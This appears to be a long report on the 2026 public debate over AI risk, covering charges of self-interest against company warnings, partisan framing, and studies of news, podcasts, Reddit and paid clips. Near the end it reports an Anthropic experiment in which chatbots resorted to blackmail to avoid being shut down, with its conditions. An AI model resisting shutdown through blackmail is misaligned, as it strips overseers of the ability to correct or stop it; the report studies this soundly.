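If the warnings were only promotion, people with no company to promote should also be less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also writes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. The figures he quotes don't separate company researchers from the rest, so they support only the claim that such concern is common outside the companies. Academics may also gain a little from the belief that their field matters enormously, though much less than a company's shareholders do.

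Alexander's two best-known examples are Hinton and Bengio, and he writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Bengio, an academic who began campaigning that same year, is a clearer example of someone who warned about AI without having a product to sell.

People who leave the companies provide a further test of whether the warnings are a sales pitch, because they no longer draw a salary there. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Coxon's case drew more suspicion. Huxiu, citing Axios, writes that he had been at Anthropic for little more than four months and left two months before he would have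 received his first equity. Some took his short stay as a sign that the event was staged, but leaving when he did also meant giving up that equity. Huxiu found that neither those who believed him nor those who called the episode an operation had produced conclusive evidence. Former employees can have interests of their own, such as donations to a new non-profit or a public profile, but these do not depend on selling AI.

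Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). He added that executives and senior researchers tend to soften their language for the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express more fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, which would weaken the charge. But this is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check.

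The charge of self-interest is more convincing when critics apply it to the proposed remedies than to the warnings. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that every measure in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, because the government would oblige competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He is especially critical of the plan to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and predicts that if they earn a fraction of what the employees alongside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop its fraud.

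Amodei's later proposals answer part of this criticism. At the end of November he published a second essay with a draft legal framework. As Parekh describes it, a government agency could block the training of a model as well as its release, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied with the rules could still face lawsuits. A firm seeking light regulation of its own design would be unlikely to ask for these provisions, since they would bind Anthropic first. But rules that burden a large company can still favour it over smaller competitors. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require frontier developers to hire independent evaluators and defend their systems against well-resourced nation states. A company with billions in revenue can absorb such costs more easily than a new one trying to catch up.

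In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Cowen (2026) argues that AI CEOs can be both sincere and self-interested. In his view, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the world would be safest if their own company won the race, so altruism and ambition lead them to do the same things. He expects them to worry about safety, but to worry even more about losing. He advises watching the companies' spending on computing power, which was still rising in September amid the talk of a pause.

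This evidence makes it very unlikely that company heads invented the danger, but it does not show that they have judged the danger correctly. There is still good reason to be suspicious of any bill they helped write.

### Critics with something to sell

Huang's interest is at least as clear as Amodei's. In September 2026 Amodei suggested limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Parekh points out that this cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while the limits on dangerous capabilities that Amodei now prefers would not. Nvidia therefore gains when the public and Congress discount the warnings. Huang may be right about jobs, but his confidence is no better evidence than Amodei's alarm.

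LeCun says he is not worried about AI risk, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. But he and Amodei each expressed their views for years before founding their companies, and that consistency should count equally for both. Sacks comes from venture capital, whose profits depend on the startups he wants to protect from regulation.

Other sceptics, such as Gebru and Mitchell, have no product to sell, and their doubts deserve more weight than those of Nvidia or a rival laboratory. Informed people with no commercial interest therefore disagree about whether the danger is real.

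### The charge of distraction

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argued that such talk fuels a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects take attention away from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would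 distract anyone.

They found little support. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Politicians had not stopped addressing present harms either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The philosophers also questioned the second step, since attention to one kind of risk can raise interest in others. They conceded that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

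One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he may also have an interest in the conclusion. They cite search trends showing that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Only an experiment, such as the one at the University of Zurich, could settle that.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argued that the worse the outcome a warning describes, the less likely that outcome must be before it is safe to ignore the warning. Emergency room doctors follow this rule when they treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, so as not to miss a real one.

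Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the concern, and he argues that they could not have had the expertise to justify it.

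One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough outcome. Price agrees that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but notes that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on trusting those experts, so the charge of self-interest matters here. Price says that decision-makers should ignore attacks on a whistleblower's motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. His rule also doesn't determine how a newspaper or a government should divide its time. He recommends studying both kinds of risk together, since the same institutions will have to deal with both.

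Barrett starts from the opposite view but recommends a similar policy. He finds the talk of killer robots overly alarmist, but argues that anyone who fears the worst should begin with guardrails against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. In New Jersey that September, he watched voters question a member of Congress about both data centres and self-improving machines taking over the world.

### The charge of inconsistency

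Sacks answered the September essay by asking, in effect, why people who say AI might kill everyone keep building it. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented his answer to conservative readers as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". Two days later Barrett, who wants Congress to regulate AI, argued similarly that if Amodei believes companies must slow down, he should slow his own. Karpf added that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". JD Vance, the vice-president, said that the companies were begging the government to regulate them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added in its headline that nobody seemed willing to slow the race.

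The usual reply is that a company that stops alone achieves little. If two laboratories would both prefer a slower race but only one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger arrives at about the same time, with the less cautious firm in control. The danger recedes if both slow down, so each can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while continuing to race without one. Amodei had made a similar argument about countries earlier in 2026, when he wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he wanted a slowdown and his plan included Chinese cooperation, so critics can fairly ask what had changed about China in the meantime.

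Another problem with the reply is that every company in a race can make it, including the most reckless, so no amount of danger would oblige any of them to stop. It is weakest for the leading company, which has some room to slow down without falling behind, and Karpf argued in September that Anthropic was winning.

Since then the companies have done some of what the critics asked. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed at the end of November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Neither company needed the federal government's permission, which supports Sacks and Barrett on that point, and both steps make it harder to say that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. But two weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic still went public in November.

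Even if AI companies were complete hypocrites, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, answers the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer with the advice "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have the best chance of preventing disaster before a superintelligence exists. But the advice works only if everyone able to build such a system follows it, and the companies say they continue because they have no assurance that everyone will.

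### The charges on the right and the left

Partisan writers have tied these arguments to grievances their readers already hold. In *Mollie Hemingway*, LaChance (2026) relayed the views of Hemingway, editor of the conservative magazine The Federalist, who said that the people behind AI "hysteria" wanted control "for a post-Trump environment" so they could impose censorship and keep competitors out for decades. Sacks's economic complaint about startups thus became a warning about who would hold power after Trump. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026), published the same day, presented Amodei's essay and Newsom's promise not to run for president against Kamala Harris as two events that were not what they seemed.

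On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needed no regulation and urged readers of The New Republic not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah and Hemingway both distrust the companies but disagree about the remedy. He fears that the companies will write weak rules, while she fears that rules will give them control. If voters take cues from such writers, Democrats and Republicans could grow equally suspicious of AI companies while disagreeing more about regulation.

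The columns cannot show whether voters take these cues. The number of such statements is also a poor measure of how many people hold the view, because groups on both sides of the AI debate have paid online creators to repeat their messages.

The camps sound further apart on legal liability than they are. Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies. Karpf approvingly cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and thinks the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm from its products. Amodei, whom both men accuse of seeking rules that suit Anthropic, wrote in November that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from being sued.

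## What is said about AI risk in the press, on podcasts and on social media

Researchers now often measure the wider debate about AI risk by using language models to analyze large collections of articles, interviews and posts. This lets them cover far more text than they could read themselves, but the models' mistakes end up in the results.

### Newspapers and news sites

The Wall Street Journal now covers AI risks routinely. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of the newspaper's articles about these risks rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, especially sharply after 2022. The Journal is written for investors, so many of these articles probably concern companies and regulation rather than extinction.

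In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined whether North American journalists are unusually gloomy about AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and reduced it to a few keywords. The morals of North American stories were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less often about progress, prosperity and cooperation.

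Much of this difference seems to come from the general tone of North American news. Piper and Pearman compared the articles on AI with 4,000 others that their search had found but that were mainly about something else. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But about 41% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so journalists there were, if anything, less negative about AI than about other subjects. When the researchers adjusted for negative tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

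That adjustment probably removes too much, because a story that warns of a danger is negative partly because it warns. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem and is the better evidence, although the 4,000 articles were not a random sample of the news. The models also rated AI stories about politics the most negative and those about healthcare, computer chips and finance mostly positive. Readers' impressions of AI may therefore depend on which sections of the news they read.

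*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked for political differences in how American outlets cover AI's harms. GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into seven categories. The study then compared 69 American outlets, using ratings of political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles about AI's harms that mentioned each kind of risk.

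| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Jobs, inequality and the environment | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

These figures understate the political difference, because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often warned of opposite harms within the same category. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke" or remove conservative views from the internet, while left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread far-right material. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and on a woman eight months pregnant whom police wrongly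 arrested after a facial recognition error. Readers on both sides might therefore agree in a poll that AI bias is a serious problem, but disagree about whom it harms and want opposite remedies.

Allaham and colleagues found that when American outlets covered the safety and failures of AI systems, left-leaning ones wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable software, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. They gave examples of this contrast but did not measure how common it was. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same researchers compared coverage across 27 countries and found existential risks in 9.1% of the relevant articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. This gap is weak evidence of a political difference, because GPT-4o categorized the harms and, in a test, put about one in seven into a plainly wrong category.

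More seriously, both studies missed newspapers behind paywalls because the researchers could read only articles that were free online, and only about 460 articles came from right-leaning American outlets. Their coverage also ends in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and two years before Sanders, Cruz and Trump were giving voters mixed cues about AI.

### How podcast guests argue

Long interviews give speakers hours to explain their reasoning about AI risk, so they reveal much more of it than counts of risks in newspapers do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Many scientists and executives on both sides of the argument have appeared on the podcast, and Amodei made his remark about AI "leaders" there.

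The researchers had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then break each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and produced the final version.

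Speakers often leave out steps in an argument that they think are obvious. For example, someone who says "this system could deceive its operators, so we should not build it" has left out the judgement that the danger outweighs the benefits. The models filled in such steps on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent.

This process produced 1,943 conclusions. The median argument had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers almost always stated their facts and forecasts, but left out 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, so shortening an interview can remove slightly more of a pessimist's argument.

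To find out where people disagree about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones. Excluding pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person left 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, according to the models, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to find the premises that clashed and to separate the basic disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one first.

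Some kinds of premise are more common than others, so they would clash more often even by chance. For instance, if 30% of the premises in two arguments concern causes, about 30% of the clashes should too. The table compares these expected shares with the actual shares of basic disagreements, for existential risk and for jobs.

| What speakers disagreed about | Existential risk: actual | Existential risk: expected | Jobs: actual | Jobs: expected |
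|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

People who argued about existential risk disagreed mainly about how AI works and what it will do. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people, or that the technology would advance faster than people could oversee it. Optimists answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that a designed machine lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. Disagreements about jobs were mainly about forecasts, specifically whether new work would replace the old as it has before. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these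 arguments to be sure.

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about forecasts or causes, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who fears that the debate will turn into a clash of identities. Koçak and colleagues warn that such disagreements could still harden into conflicts over values.

One objection is that people often keep their values to themselves, so anyone studying transcripts could mistake silence for agreement. The researchers reply that their method recovers unstated values. They also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months and likewise disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The second reply is stronger because the first relies on a model's inferences about what speakers meant. But the experts in that project ended up little closer to agreement, so a dispute that evidence could settle may still last a long time.

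Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the models' summaries, rather than the original interviews, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the comparisons between speakers. Podcast guests are mostly experts and technologists, and people who know less about the technology may disagree more about values or about whom to trust.

### An example: LeCun and Yampolskiy

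One pair from the study shows how much reasoning can lie behind a short conclusion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI will be uncontrollable, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues found eight premises in his argument:

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible (fact).
2. Controlling a superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual safety machine (definition).
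3. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves and will interact with malevolent people (forecast).
4. Existential risks allow no second chance, unlike failures in cybersecurity (fact).
5. Guaranteeing safety for ever would mean writing the most complex software in history without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more (cause).
6. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (fact, unstated).
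7. Mathematical checks on software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software modifies itself (fact).
8. A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last (cause).

LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He had fifteen premises, which fall into three groups by subject:

- **Gradual progress and control.** Superintelligence will arrive step by step, and people are wrong to imagine a single event in which one machine takes over. Engineers can start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, including explicit ones such as "obey humans". People have little reason to give AI a desire to dominate. Jet engines became safer through decades of refinement, and better AI will likewise be easier to control. Many groups will build AI at once, so good systems can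 fight any that go rogue.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Language models add little to what search engines and libraries offer. Building such weapons takes practical expertise that a model cannot supply, and even states avoid using biological ones.
- **Persuasion and countermeasures.** Each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and it will work like a spam filter. Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Breakthroughs in AI will also spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

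The models identified seven conflicts between the two arguments and traced them to three basic disagreements. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by a rogue one, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that nobody survives.

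Suppose an editor cuts each interview down to its conclusion. Someone who watches the Yampolskiy clip hears that controlling superintelligence is impossible, but not that he means a guarantee that lasts for ever, which is a very high standard. A viewer who would accept a small risk, as airline passengers do, could agree with most of his premises and still think the project worth attempting. The clip also leaves out Yampolskiy's answer to this viewer, his fourth premise, that there is no second chance.

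Viewers of the LeCun clip hear that the risks are manageable, but not that his case depends heavily on slow progress. If AI suddenly became much more capable, engineers would have less time to add the guardrails he is counting on. His claim about language models and weapons also needs rechecking with each new model. Viewers who have heard only his conclusion don't know what evidence would show whether he is right, so they have to rely on cues.

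The clips in this example are imaginary. Koçak and colleagues did not test how viewers interpret shortened interviews, and a good editor could keep the most important premise. But AFP did make this kind of cut when it repeated Amodei's prediction about AI "leaders" and left out the laboratory he was describing.

### How warnings become simpler

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They also discussed these topics with people who work in AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

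Three debates stood out. The first is whether experts design an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge as companies add data and computing power. The others are whether AI is a tool or something more like a co-worker, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. The first debate closely matches the division that Koçak and colleagues found on existential risk. Because the two teams used different sources and methods, the match makes it more likely that the division is real.

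When the interviewees discussed moral questions about AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks and rarely weighed the two together. Some avoided the subject. One man said he finds words like "catastrophic" too alarming and will "switch off completely". One interview doesn't show how common this reaction is, but it is a reason to doubt that stronger wording always makes a warning more effective.

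Anthis and colleagues also describe how simplification can reverse a warning's effect. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As people repeat the message, the call for regulation drops out, and the remaining claim excites investors who want to build superintelligence first. Their example is Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The researchers present this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure how often it happens.

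### Hostility on Reddit

Podcast guests are usually polite about their opponents, but people on social media often are not. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it. The other four, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general.

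After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers used a language model to label the remaining 335,000 or so posts. The model labelled a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Criticism of AI or of a company did not count as toxic unless it became insulting.

By this measure, 30.0% of posts were toxic in the communities devoted to the fight over AI, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in communities that defend AI and 29.1% in those that oppose it, but individual communities varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. The targets of the toxic posts differed more clearly:

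| Type of community | Most common target | Share of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Defends AI | People who oppose AI | 67.2% |
| Opposes AI | People who support AI | 46.5% |
| General discussion | AI systems and companies | 67.5% |

Angry users in general forums mostly insult the technology and the companies that make it, while those in the committed communities more often insult one another. This hostility between users resembles affective polarisation, but the camps form around AI rather than political parties. The study doesn't cover how the users vote.

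The hostility in these forums is also a poor measure of how people respond to warnings of catastrophe or extinction, because much of the fight is about art. The community r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the posts from the side that defends AI, and r/ArtistHate and r/Ai_art_is_not_art were among the largest communities on the other side. Across both sides, communities with "art" or "artist" in their names contributed 37% of the posts analysed, while r/AIDangers contributed about 2%. Names are only a rough guide to what people discuss, and the largest community, r/antiai, could cover anything. But users in these forums often have a direct grievance, such as an artist's lost commission or an insult aimed at someone who enjoys making pictures with AI.

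In a test on posts that people had already labelled, about a quarter of the posts the language model labelled toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of community remained when they corrected for these errors. Some of the gap may still reflect stricter moderation in the general forums, because the researchers could not label posts that moderators had already removed.

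In the committed communities, the proportion of posts that were toxic rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off, while the number of posts kept growing. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the Japanese animators Studio Ghibli. More people joined the argument and the number of posts rose by 141%, but the proportion that were toxic hardly changed.

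### Which wording spreads

A hostile post matters more if many people share it. The best-known research on this sharing is about political messages. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) studied 563,312 messages about three contested moral and political issues. It counted words that carry both a moral judgement and an emotion, such as "shameful". Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, so a message that would otherwise get 100 retweets would be expected to get about 120 with one such word and 144 with two. According to *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024), which summarises this research, the effect was stronger among people on the same political side than between the two sides.

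*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. Each word that referred to the opposing political side, such as a politician's name or "leftist", was associated with about 67% more sharing (41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress). Each moral-emotional word was again associated with more sharing, but only by about 10%, half the original estimate. Words about the author's own side were not reliably associated with sharing. Posts about opponents also drew many more "angry" reactions, and the pattern was much the same for liberals and conservatives.

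These figures describe which posts people shared, but do not prove that the wording caused the sharing. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets announced that Trump had been impeached. It counted as a post about an opponent because it contained Trump's name, but the news would have spread in almost any wording. Rathje and colleagues controlled for factors such as an account's number of followers, but could not control for how important each event was.

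*Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which emotional, moralised messages strengthened moral conviction about political issues for at least two weeks, among both liberals and conservatives. Platforms may also encourage such language, since users who express outrage get more likes and reposts and learn to express more of it.

Later studies suggest that the effects depend on the situation. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan American accounts in 2024. Hostility to the other side was still usually the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity with one's own side became a much stronger predictor right after the attempt to assassinate Trump and again after Joe Biden left the presidential race. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* examined the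 same question in Ukraine, in the six months before and after Russia's 2022 invasion, because most earlier research had been American.

Scientific news may spread differently. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that in tweets mentioning COVID-19 research, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect. This is a reason not to assume that angry messages always spread the most, especially about AI, which people discuss as both science and politics.

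None of these studies tested posts about AI. Zhang and colleagues measured insults in such posts but not how far the posts spread. The 67% figure is particularly hard to apply, because Rathje and colleagues counted the names of parties and politicians, and an attack on "AI bros" or "doomers" contains neither. Posts that tie AI to a party are a closer match. If the pattern holds for them, Noah's remark that Trump is "a fool" for opposing regulation should spread further among Democrats than his argument about who should write the rules. Democrats who saw only the remark would learn that Trump opposes regulation, but not what is wrong with letting AI companies draft their own regulations.

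## Short clips and paid promotion

Many of the people who cut interviews into clips are freelancers whose pay depends on views. A podcast guest may spend ten minutes qualifying a prediction, but the editor earns nothing extra for keeping the qualifications. AI investors and groups that warn about AI also promote their views more directly, by paying influencers and buying advertising.

### How an interview becomes a clip

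Emrah Bayraktar, a 25-year-old from Antwerp, used to post snippets of influencers' interviews to Instagram. He now runs a network of 40,000 freelance "clippers", according to *The clipping economy*, a story by the American radio network NPR that Michigan Public published. He says their average age is between 16 and 24.

A company uses a marketplace such as Content Rewards or Vyro to advertise a rate per 1,000 views. Clippers then search a long recording for a provocative moment, add music and post the result. They often upload dozens of copies to several platforms, hoping that one will spread widely. Recent offers have included 50 cents per 1,000 views for Polymarket (a prediction market), $1 for Major League Baseball and $25 for an AI startup's product. Polymarket's total budget was $70,000, enough to buy 140 million views.

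This system pays clippers the same for a viewer who understands the speaker as for one who is furious over a misunderstanding. If a qualification makes people swipe away, it costs the clipper money. Amodei had good reason to expect that anyone clipping his interview, even someone with no opinion about AI, would cut his doubts about dates.

Many viewers see only the clips. The political streamer Hasan Piker gets about 33,000 views for an average livestream and more than 700,000 for an average clip, though some of those will be repeat viewings. Strangers have told Ed Elson, who co-hosts a business podcast, that they love his clips but don't listen to the show.

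### What AI risk clips cost

In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about California's vetoed AI safety bill, asked for $40,000 in donations on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public. He wanted to spend 20 weeks posting clips about AI on TikTok and YouTube, taken from interviews with people such as Hinton, Altman and Yudkowsky.

His clips had drawn about 500,000 views a week over the previous two weeks. In his best case, that would continue and donors would pay $4 per 1,000 views. At his four-week average of 325,000 views a week, they would pay about $6. He estimated that TikTok advertisements cost $5 to $15 per 1,000 views and held people's attention less well.

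The project then did better than his best case, going by the totals he posted for its first two fortnights.

| | Views per week | Cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 325,000 | $6.15 |
| Best case | 500,000 | $4.00 |
| 10–23 August | 1.3 million | $1.54 |
| 24 August–7 September | 1.2 million | $1.67 |

A few clips accounted for much of this success. In the first fortnight, a clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, drew 1.2 million of the 2.6 million views. Without it, the cost would have been $2.86 per 1,000 views.

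Many of the views were also for clips that contained no warning. Trazzi sorted his clips into those fully about AI safety, those partly about it, and those that merely showed that AI is "a big deal". He hoped the popular clips would lead viewers to the more serious ones. The most popular of the five examples he gave donors, with 600,000 views, showed Altman explaining that ChatGPT conversations might not stay private in a lawsuit. The two clips fully about safety drew 231,000 of the five clips' 1.39 million views, or one in six. If the whole project had that mix, a cost of $4 per 1,000 views would mean about $24 per 1,000 views of clips fully about safety. Trazzi chose the examples himself, so the real proportion may have been different.

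Some donors thought Trazzi was asking for too much. Marcus Abramovitch, who declined to contribute, believed that students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. Trazzi replied that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts and two or three more editing. He cut three to five clips a day and posted only the best. He received a salary instead of a fee per view, but he had promised donors millions of views, so he too had a reason to choose clips that were likely to spread.

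Titles can matter as much as the choice of clip. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Only the title had changed, so it probably caused much of the increase, though YouTube may have started recommending the video for other reasons.

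According to Huxiu, the two models most prone to blackmail in the experiment chose it in 96% of runs, but the researchers had deliberately closed off almost every legitimate alternative. None of the 16 models tested resorted to blackmail when they faced neither a threat of shutdown nor a conflict with the company's goals. Anthropic also wrote that it had never seen such behaviour in real use. Huxiu complains that headlines and short videos kept the 96% and dropped the conditions. It did not count how often this happened, but the conditions do take much longer to explain than the number.

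### Counting minutes instead of views

A view of a one-minute clip and a view of a long documentary count equally in the figures above. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed to measure "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" instead:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three terms are ratings. The audience rating is higher when the funder especially wants to reach the viewers. The fidelity rating reflects how faithfully the video conveys the argument, and the message rating reflects how well its message fits the funder's aims. Dividing the total by the cost gives the result per dollar.

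The table applies the formula to the Schmidt clip and to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about the dangers of superintelligence. The view counts and the film's length are real, but the clip's length, the shares watched and the ratings are assumptions.

| | Schmidt clip | *Writing Doom* |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.2 million | 507,000 |
| Length | 1 minute | 27 minutes |
| Share watched | One half | One third |
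| Viewer minutes | 600,000 | 4.56 million |
| Audience × fidelity × message | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 × 1 × 1 |
| Quality-adjusted viewer minutes | 150,000 | 4.56 million |

The film has fewer than half as many views as the clip but nearly eight times as many viewer minutes. Applying the ratings increases its lead to about thirty times, though someone who rated the clip more generously would find a much smaller lead.

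The comparison is closer when cost is included. *Writing Doom* won a $20,000 prize. If it also cost that much to make, it delivered about 228 viewer minutes per dollar, before adjusting for the ratings. Trazzi's clips cost about $1.60 per 1,000 views over the first two fortnights. If each view lasted half a minute, the clips delivered about 312 viewer minutes per dollar, more than the film. Adjusting for the low ratings would cut that to 78.

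The formula also gives every minute the same value. People probably learn more from their first minute about AI risk than from their hundredth, so clips that reach new people may be worth more. Trazzi made this argument, though his data suggested that he was mostly reaching people over 24 in rich countries, not the younger viewers he had hoped for.

Abramovitch answered that short videos rarely lead anyone to act. He asked when anybody had last done something because of a video of a minute or less. He meant actions such as changing careers, joining a protest or writing to the government, which are more likely after a long podcast or a book.

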